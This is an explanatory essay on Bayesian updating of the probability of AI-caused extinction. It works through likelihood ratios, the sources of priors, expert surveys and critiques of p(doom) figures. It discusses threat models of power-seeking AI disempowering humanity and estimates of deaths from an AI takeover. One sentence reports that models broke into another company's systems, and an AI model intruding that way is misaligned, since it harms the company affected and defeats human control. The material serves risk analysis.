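# Updating the Probability of AI-Caused Extinction on Weak Evidence

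## Bayes' rule and the size of an update

AI researchers, forecasters and company heads often state a probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Nearly all the evidence that could change such a figure is indirect, such as the release of more capable models, research on how those models behave, and governments' decisions to pass or drop laws. Bayes' rule is a theorem for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

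A person who puts the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 5% (an illustrative assumption) reads that a new model has broken the record on a hard mathematics test. How much should she change her estimate?

The 5% is her confidence, given what she knows, that AI will kill everyone in the twenty-first century. She finds this about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty. The figure cannot be a share of centuries in which it happens, because there will be only one twenty-first century. People dispute whether anyone can defend such a starting figure, but the arithmetic of revising it is the same either way.

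### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Her 5% is a prior probability, the probability she gives a hypothesis before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Once she has updated on the mathematics record, her new figure (the posterior probability) becomes the prior for whatever she reads next.

The revision is easiest to calculate using odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19.

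The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose, for illustration, that she thinks this year's record had a 90% chance of happening if AI is going to cause extinction by 2100, and a 75% chance if it is not. The ratio is then 0.90/0.75, or 1.2.

Bayes' rule then takes this form:

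posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The derivation is short, and *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a paper on AI systems that make forecasts, goes through it line by line. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(E | H) for the probability of E given H. The usual form of Bayes' rule gives one equation for the hypothesis and one for its negation:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

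P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one gives the odds form. The term P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence, appears in both and cancels.

The reader of the news multiplies her prior odds of 1/19 by the likelihood ratio of 1.2 and gets 0.063. To convert these odds to a probability, she divides them by one plus the odds. That gives 0.063/1.063, or 5.9%, so the record should move her from 5% to 5.9%. A ratio of 2 would have moved her to 9.5%, and a ratio of 10 to 34.5%.

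She also has to say how she would have changed her estimate if there had been no record. On her assumptions, a year without one had a 10% chance if extinction is coming and a 25% chance if it is not. That ratio of 0.4 would have lowered her estimate to about 2.1%. The average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her starting estimate. She expected a record with a probability of about 76%, so the average is 0.76 × 5.9% + 0.24 × 2.1%, or about 5%. Somebody who raises the estimate after each record but doesn't lower it after a year without one is making a mistake that, over enough years, will push the estimate arbitrarily close to 100%.

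*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, argues that the size of an update depends mostly on the bottom of the fraction. A genuine result almost always looks convincing, so the top is close to 1 and can't vary much. The bottom is how often a false result looks just as convincing, and people tend to forget it. They can easily see that a world on its way to an AI catastrophe would contain impressive AI. For the mathematics record, the main question is how probable the record was in a world where AI never kills everyone.

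The same ratio changes the probability by very different amounts for people with different priors. All the priors and ratios in the table below are illustrative assumptions, and the outcome is extinction by 2100.

| Prior probability | Ratio 1/2 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 0.99% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 34.5% |
| 25% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 40.0% | 76.9% |

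In the column for a ratio of 2, the sceptic at 0.1% moves by a tenth of a percentage point and the worried person at 25% moves by fifteen points, although both give the evidence the same weight. Someone who saw only these shifts might conclude that the sceptic had dismissed the evidence. The sceptic's starting probability is so low that even a ratio of 10 raises it to just under 1%.

Doctors live with this all the time, and they have better data. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, take a 45-year-old in southern India, where about 2.5% of people over 40 have a form of the eye disease glaucoma. A scan of the patient's nerve fibres comes back positive. Such a scan is positive in about 60% of people with the disease and 3% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 20. That is a big number for a single test, and the patient still probably does not have glaucoma.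 Parikh and colleagues arrive at 38%. (They round the starting odds up to 0.03; without the rounding the answer is 34%.)

### Weight of evidence

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Alan Turing used this in 1941, when he was breaking ciphers and needed to combine many small clues. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant that year, recounts in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing scored each clue by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Turing called the unit a ban, after the town of Banbury, where the scoring sheets were printed. One ban is a likelihood ratio of ten, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already called the same logarithm the weight of evidence in 1878, though Turing did not know this.

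Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the formula "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 has zero weight, and ratios below 1 have negative weights. Ratios of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 correspond very closely to 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans, which makes the scale easy to use without a calculator.

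On this scale a probability of 5% is −12.8 decibans, and the mathematics record adds 0.8. The evidence would have to total 12.8 decibans to bring the reader from 5% to an even chance, and 30 to bring the sceptic there from 0.1%.

Good also liked logarithms because they avoid a failure in a natural way to measure evidence, which is to subtract the old probability from the new one. He compared moves from 50% to 75%, from 75% to 100% and from 90% to 115%. All three are the same size by subtraction, but the second amounts to total proof and the third is impossible.

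His dice example shows how weights of evidence add up. A die is either fair or loaded, and a loaded one gives a six one time in three. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, which adds 3 decibans. Any other throw multiplies the odds by 4/5, which subtracts about 1. Three sixes in ten throws therefore raise the odds by only a little over 2 decibans, a factor of roughly 1.7. If the die is fair, one throw in six will on average still be a six, which points the wrong way with about three times the weight of any other throw. Turing noticed that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1, as it does for the fair die, where 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. Likewise, even if AI never causes extinction, there will be some evidence that it is about to.

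Evidence is weak when its likelihood ratio is close to 1, say between 1/2 and 2, and diagnostic when the ratio is far from 1 in either direction. In Good's units, the weak range is between −3 and +3 decibans. Good thought the smallest change that human judgment can perceive was about a deciban, or perhaps half of one, so weak evidence covers a few noticeable steps in either direction, and the update from the mathematics record is barely large enough to notice. The boundary at 2 matches medical practice. The scale in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* classes ratios from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 2 as minimal changes in the likelihood of disease, and only those above 10 or below 0.1 as large and often conclusive changes. *Clinical classification in low back pain*, a review of diagnostic rules, counts a finding as useful only if the ratio is at least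 2 or at most 0.5.

"Minimal" may suit a clinician deciding whether to treat a patient, but it is misleading for someone deciding how much society should spend to avoid extinction. A likelihood ratio just under 2 raises the news reader's probability from 5% to a little over 9%, which nearly doubles her estimate of the expected loss.

Weights add only when the pieces of evidence are independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. News about AI often does not meet this condition, unlike throws of a die. Sixteen unrelated records with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise a reader's probability from 5% to about 49%, while sixteen newspaper reports of a single record should raise it only to 5.9%. The order of the evidence does not affect the total. Good suggested imagining the evidence in a different order to check one's judgment, which is sensible after reading something alarming.

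### Extinction, existential catastrophe and mass death

Bayes' rule needs a hypothesis that will turn out either true or false, and a lot of public talk about AI risk does not specify one. People often give a p(doom), their probability of an AI doomsday. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. According to the article, some people mean literal extinction by "doom" and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. None of the four figures comes with a date either, so it is hard to know whether Musk and Hinton agree.

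Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans, and the exact threshold varies between studies. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a forecasting contest in which subject experts debated with superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). In that contest, extinction meant a fall in the world population below 5,000.

An existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction because it also includes a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, even if billions of people live on. The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was, and half of them answered 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That 5% covers both outcomes, so it is a mistake to quote it as the chance of extinction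 alone.

A mass-death catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, uses this outcome in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history would meet this threshold, because the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades.

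These outcomes overlap, but they don't form a scale from mild to severe. An engineered pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would be a mass-death catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors recovered. A permanent seizure of power by AI systems would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

An estimate of AI risk depends heavily on which outcome it covers. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough and very speculative guesses from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25% if misaligned AIs (systems that go badly against their developers' intentions) have seized effectively all power. In expectation, about half of the people now living would die. The extinction figure is this low because keeping humans alive would take very little of such AIs' resources, so even a slight motive to do it might be enough.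 Suppose someone gives 20% to an AI takeover this century, accepts the 25%, and sees no other way for AI to wipe out humanity. Her probability of extinction is 5%, so the same view gives 20% or 5% depending on whether the outcome is takeover or extinction.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the outcome. Say she reads something that has a likelihood ratio of 2 for takeover and no bearing on what the AIs would do afterwards. Her probability of takeover rises from 20% to 33%, and her probability of extinction rises from 5% to 8.3%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 for extinction. This ratio is lower because she expects some humans to survive in most futures where AI takes over. Those futures count as "no extinction", so they raise the probability of the evidence given no extinction, which is the ratio's denominator.

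Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Redwood Research counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, so some of that 5% may be for extinction well after 2100. In the survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a mass-death catastrophe from AI a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, assuming AI progress stays slow. The 2100 figure is 25 times the 2030 figure, even though the experts, outcome and scenario are the same.

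The size of an update also depends on the date by which extinction is forecast. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the reader of the mathematics record gives extinction a probability of 1% by 2035 and 5% by 2100. She concludes from the record that dangerous AI will come a few years sooner but will be no more dangerous. She might reasonably raise her probabilities to 2% by 2035 and 5.1% by 2100. The record's likelihood ratio would then be about 2 for extinction by 2035 and about 1.02 for extinction by 2100.

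## Where the starting probability comes from

The newspaper reader's 5% was only an assumption for the arithmetic. Updating a real estimate requires a defensible starting probability. For this, forecasters have looked to humanity's record of survival, the history of comparable events, chains of premises, and surveys. Their figures range from under 0.01% to well over 50%, partly because they are estimating the probability of different outcomes.

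### The record of survival

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this record to estimate how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, could have been. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − r)^200,000. That chance is 10% if r is 1 in 87,000, and less than one in a million if r is 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and using that longer record lowers the probable bound to 1 in 870,000.

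Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, these bounds come to roughly 0.5%, 0.09% and 0.009%. They are upper limits, so the natural risk may be much smaller. They don't limit the risk from AI, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can give no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced. Someone who puts the probability of human extinction this century at 5% must therefore think that nearly all of the risk comes from things people have made or done.

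A well-known objection to any argument from survival is that nobody can observe their own extinction. On this view, anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was high or low. Observing survival has a probability of 1 in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence about the risk. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that we underestimate some dangers for this reason, since our past can't include catastrophes that would have prevented us from existing.

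The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad story suggests what is wrong with the objection. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he survives. He could never have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, because his survival was far more probable if they did. Survival has a probability of 1 only if we assume beforehand that someone survived to observe it. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas also rejects the supposed bias.

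Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but much of that dispute doesn't affect estimates based on other records. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bounds against the lifespans of other mammals and other hominins, whose extinctions humans can observe. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the age of the Earth. If cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before an accident had time to happen. Because the Earth formed rather late, they calculated that such accidents happen less than once in a billion years.

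The same reasoning applies to the observation that AI has not caused human extinction so far. If AI had carried, for example, a 1% yearly risk of extinction for the past three years, humanity would still have had a 97% chance of surviving them. Compared with no risk, that gives a likelihood ratio of 0.97, so our survival is very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

### Reference classes

A base rate for AI has to come from a reference class of comparable cases, and people have proposed very different ones.

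An obvious reference class for AI is new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened. After n trials without the event, it gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the event will happen on the next trial. If history contains 100 major technologies, the rule gives AI about a 1% chance of causing extinction, and if it contains 1,000, about 0.1%. Both counts are illustrative, and nobody knows the right way to count. Most of these technologies, like the plough and the telephone, could not have killed everyone however people used them. If we count only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, there are two trials and the rule gives 25%.

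Sceptics often prefer to base the starting probability on the class of failed doomsday predictions. The preacher William Miller told his followers to expect the end in the 1840s, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. Our survival is evidence that people who predict the end of the world are usually wrong. It also shows that such predictions are common when no disaster is coming, so one more should not change anyone's estimate much. But the class includes predictions based on scripture as well as ecology, and a forecaster who thinks that AI researchers have better reasons than Miller had will give it less weight.

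Species displaced by more capable ones would give a much higher base rate, well over 50%. Several kinds of human shared the planet 100,000 years ago. The Neanderthals disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. Today modern humans are the only surviving hominins, and all the other great apes are endangered. But people design AI systems and can test them before release, which Neanderthals could not do with modern humans. Modern humans also wanted the same food and land as Neanderthals, and how far AI systems would compete with people for resources is part of what the forecaster is trying to find out.

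The choice of reference class thus determines nearly the whole answer. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) treat this as a matter of degree. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data it uses, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to classify. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who said a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is far harder still. In their view, we can learn nothing from animal extinctions and industrial revolutions about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI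 or lose control of it.

### Multiplying premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith instead broke one path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The probabilities are his own, and the last column is their running product.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
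|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
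| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to above 10%. None of these numbers is a probability of extinction. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. If so, the 5.4% in the fifth row implies a probability of extinction of a little over 1%.

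The method makes a forecaster show where her estimate comes from. It also limits how far news about one premise can raise the total. If someone accepts Carlsmith's numbers and then becomes certain of the first premise, her total rises only from 5.1% to 7.9%, unless the same news changes her view of the later premises.

Multiplying the probabilities of several premises compounds small errors in each one. Six premises at 60% each give 4.7%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 90% give 53%, but few people can tell by introspection whether their confidence in a premise is 60% or 80%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls one version of this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to put any step near 100%, so anyone who splits an event into enough steps can make it look improbable. The premises also cover only one way AI could cause extinction. An engineered pandemic that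 people start with AI's help would not satisfy them, though it might kill just as many people.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts has run its survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the 2023 round, they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent got one of three questions about the same outcome, extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

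| What the question gives as the cause | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | Median 5%, mean 15.7% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | Median 10%, mean 20.5% | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |

The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the median answer to the general question about AI advances was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The mean of all 1,489 answers across the three wordings was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

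The median probability given by AI researchers doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this doesn't mean that researchers in general think the risk has doubled. People answer such questions in round numbers, and in 2023 between 41% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, already gave 10% or more. A modest number of people moving from 5% to 10% is therefore enough to double the median. The odds rose by a factor of about 2.1 measured by the median, but only about 1.2 measured by the mean. AI Impacts had suggested a similar explanation in *2022 ai expert survey results* for an oddity in the table. The question about losing control of AI got a higher median than the question about AI advances causing a catastrophe, even though losing control is only one way for that to happen and so can't be more probable.

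Individual answers also vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that the quartiles of the December 2024 answers are 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. A non-expert who adopts 10% as her prior is using the median answer from a field without a consensus.

Scientific American reported that some critics object to the question itself, complaining that its framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. Ezra Karger and colleagues found stronger evidence that wording matters. When they gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the AI Impacts series, Grace (2025) doubts that the researchers' 5% conceals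 a similar confusion, because a person whose real guess was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give somewhat higher answers, even though they have presumably come across other rare risks.

Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to take part in the surveys, which had response rates of 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. Grace thinks this cannot explain the result. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

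People who have barely considered the question give the same answer as specialists. This deals with the selection problem, but it also means that 5% may be just what a person writes when something seems unlikely but not absurd. The answer is some evidence that researchers do not dismiss the danger, but much weaker evidence that the true figure is nearer to 5% than to 1%. Grace treats the numbers as rough estimates and concedes that respondents may be thinking mostly of outcomes other than literal extinction.

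### Forecasters and people who worry for a living

Experts and superforecasters debated each other in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which asked about extinction separately from lesser catastrophes. They argued for months, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or higher, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the graph. The superforecasters had a good record on short-range questions, but they underestimated AI's later progress on several benchmarks.

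Other groups give far higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and at least one respondent put extinction itself below 10%. The organisers chose whom to invite and published answers only from people who agreed to share them. People who think the risk is negligible also seldom make a career of reducing it, so the median is very weak evidence of what a neutral expert would conclude.

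Selection was even stronger at a public Harvard event on the same subject. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate before the event was in the 40–60% range. The question, adapted from AI Impacts, asked about "unimpeded" AI development, which probably pushed the answers up. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers a series of interviews in which the researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about 50% and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at 10% or more. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the series, admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts.

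A survey can also repeat the results of earlier surveys. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. He warns that their answers probably reflect training data that include the published polls. A reader who started from the researchers' 10% and became more confident in it because the models agreed would be counting the same opinions twice.

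Surveys also differ in the outcomes they ask about. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Its examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Both are far less severe than extinction, so these estimates aren't directly comparable to those from AI Impacts, though they sound far more alarming.

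### Are the numbers good for anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They accept that one can give a probability to a unique event, and they do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise. But they think a government that uses its power to stop companies from releasing AI models owes those companies a justification, and that a probability is not a justification unless somebody can explain how they arrived at it.

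They see only three ways to set a starting probability. The first, counting past cases, fails because no past cases are similar enough to AI-caused extinction. The second, deducing the probability from a theory, works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones, and physicists can calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government. The third is personal judgment, which a forecaster can justify only by her past accuracy.

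They argue that past accuracy cannot settle the matter either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two forecast different sets of ordinary events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, reliably showed who was better. With the Brier score, another common measure, each would have to make about a trillion.

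These numbers depend heavily on the design of the test. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, and the other assumptions stayed the same, about a thousand questions would be enough for the better forecaster to get the better logarithmic score with roughly 95% probability. So researchers could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks if they tested for it. They would still have to assume that skill at forecasting rare bank failures or rare storms carries over to human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about reference classes apply fully to that assumption.

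They also suspect that the estimates are too high. Belief in the power of AI draws people into the field, and a high p(doom) can signal membership in the AI safety community. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens. They mention reasons for underestimation too, but set them aside because the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

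Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that uncertainty applies to this claim too, since it's hard to see how they could know it if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk is negligible, and the reader reasonably asks that the policies also be good if the risk is high.

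Grace replies that policymakers have to guess, because every decision to rush or regulate a technology is already a bet on its effects. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety measure costs $10 billion and would cut the probability of human extinction by one hundredth of its current value, and that a government values each of 8.3 billion lives at $1 million. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above about 1 in 8,300. A government that accepts these values and rejects the measure is acting as if the probability were lower, even if nobody in it has ever stated a figure.

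Narayanan and Kapoor would object here that when the loss is so large, almost any made-up probability will justify almost any expense. This reminds them of Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence should make people believe. They are right that a survey median alone should not justify a costly law. But the calculation becomes absurd only when the probability is tiny and nobody can say how tiny. The estimates from superforecasters and AI researchers range from roughly 0.4% to 10%, and the practical conclusions differ much less across that range than the numbers do, even allowing for the broader outcome in the researchers' question.

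They also suspect that hardly any evidence can change people's minds about AI extinction, and that forecasts therefore mostly reflect what people believed when they joined the debate. This claim matters more to someone who wants to revise an estimate. It is about likelihood ratios, and people can examine it without first agreeing on a prior.

### Being torn between two models

A person who has read all this may still not have settled on one prior. Suppose she finds two views of AI believable. The first is that AI is a normal technology that people will keep under control, and the chance of extinction this century is one in a million. The second is that AI companies are building agents that nobody knows how to control, and the chance is 10%. She can't decide between them, so she gives each a probability of 50%. These numbers are illustrative.

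Her overall probability is the weighted average:

0.5 × 0.000001 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.0500005

Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely to be correct, one putting the probability of AI-caused extinction at about one in a million and the other at 10%. Her starting probability is about 5%, because an even chance that the 10% figure is correct contributes 5% by itself. The midpoint between the two figures on a logarithmic scale, about 0.03%, would be too low. She would have to be 99.7% sure of the first view to start there.

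She now learns something that is twice as probable under the second view as under the first, and that otherwise has no bearing on extinction. Her probability for the second view rises from 50% to 67%, and her probability of extinction from 5% to 6.7%. Proof of the second view would only double her original 5% to 10%, whereas proof of the first would cut it to one in a million. Most of the change in her probability will come from deciding which view is right. Evidence about details within the first view hardly matters to her, because doubling one in a million would barely change her overall probability.

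A sceptic who gives the second view a probability of only 1% has an overall estimate of 0.1%. Another sceptic might reach the same figure because she is confident in one detailed model that produces it. Proof that AI companies cannot control their agents would raise the first sceptic's estimate a hundredfold. The second sceptic's estimate might barely change if her model already assumes poor control and relies on some other obstacle to extinction. It is therefore useful to ask people how they arrived at their prior as well as how large it is.

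Mixing can be abused, because anybody can invent a view on which doom is certain and demand that others give it at least 1% weight. The weights need reasons as much as the probabilities do, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that mixing only moves the guesswork. That is still an improvement, because people can argue about whether companies can control their agents, and to some extent they can test it.

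### What a dated prior already contains

Survey answers already reflect what the respondents knew at the time, so anyone who takes a prior from a survey needs to check when it was conducted. Someone who starts from a June 2026 survey should update only on what became known afterwards. Raising the figure because of the launch of ChatGPT would count that launch twice.

The date that matters is when respondents answered the survey, which may be long before the results were published. AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The median of 10% therefore reflects nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026, and a reader has almost two years of news to consider. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey in May and June 2026, so the reader has only a few months of news to consider. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article discusses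 the institute's survey alongside OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face. The respondents could not have known of that disclosure, so a reader may legitimately adjust the survey's estimate for it.

Respondents may already have partly accounted for news that comes after the survey. Suppose some were nearly sure in June that AI would break more records by October, whether or not it is dangerous. They have little reason to change their estimates when it does, because a new record has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for them. Other respondents will have missed news that was public when they answered, so the cut-off date only roughly marks which news the estimates already reflect.

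Bayes' rule raises a puzzle that philosophers call the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour set out in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But a fact that everyone already knows has a probability of 1 on either hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and Bayes' rule seems not to count it as evidence.

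Daniel Garber and others have answered that physicists were updating on the newly discovered connection between general relativity and Mercury's orbit, which they already knew about. Readers of AI news can do the same. Someone who heard about an incident in June but first understands an argument that it makes extinction more likely in October may change her estimate then. Her new evidence is the argument, so she should ask how probable it was that somebody would come up with one as good if AI were never going to kill everyone.

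## Why a signal can say little about extinction

Most AI news, even alarming news, should change a reader's prior only slightly, whatever that prior is. Often the event was very likely anyway. Other news is only loosely connected to extinction, makes one kind of catastrophe more likely and another less likely, or comes from someone who would have said the same thing regardless. Each of these brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, and simple formulas give the size of the effect.

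### Events that people already expected

An event E either happens or doesn't, so the probability of extinction, H, splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The second part can't be negative, so the first can't exceed P(H). Dividing by P(E) gives a ceiling on the new estimate:

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the newspaper reader puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 5% and is 90% sure that some company will release a more capable model by December. When a company does, her estimate can rise to at most 0.05/0.90, or 5.6%. It rises that far only if the release was certain in a world on its way to extinction, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.12. If she had given the release a 50% chance, her estimate could have risen to at most 10%.

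P(E) has to be the probability she gave E before it happened, and E has to include everything she learned. If she also learns that the new model is far better than anyone predicted, E is less probable and the ceiling is higher. But a high ceiling doesn't mean a large update. She might have given a 1% chance to a score of exactly 71.3% on some test, yet that score may be no more probable in a doomed world than in a safe one.

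The ceiling applies only to increases. She thinks humanity has a 95% chance of still existing on 1 January 2101, and if it does, her probability of extinction by 2100 falls to zero.

The first equation also proves the rule she met with the mathematics record, that the weighted average of her two possible future estimates equals her present one. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. Spee heard both arguments, but anyone who followed a single case heard only one. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

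Someone who raises her estimate of extinction risk when a model misbehaves in a safety test must lower it when the model behaves well. She can't raise it in both cases by arguing that a well-behaved model must be hiding something. The decrease may be small, though, if a dangerous model would probably behave well too.

LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry on the same rule, explains that the sizes of the changes must also balance. A small chance of strong evidence in one direction must be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence in the other. Say the reader gives some disaster a 2% chance of happening this year, and the disaster would raise her estimate of the chance of extinction from 5% to 50%. A year without the disaster should then lower her estimate to 4.1%.

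Although people can't expect evidence to change their own minds in a particular direction, they can expect it to change someone else's. *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in economic theory, proves that under certain conditions people expect more informative experiments to bring others closer to their own prior. Suppose a worried person puts the probability of extinction at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. They agree that a planned test has a 90% chance of an alarming result if extinction is coming and a 30% chance if it is not. On average, she expects the test to raise his estimate from 1% to 1.4%, while he expects it to lower hers from 25% to about 18%. Both are reasoning correctly, so each side in the AI debate can predict in good faith that research will prove it right.

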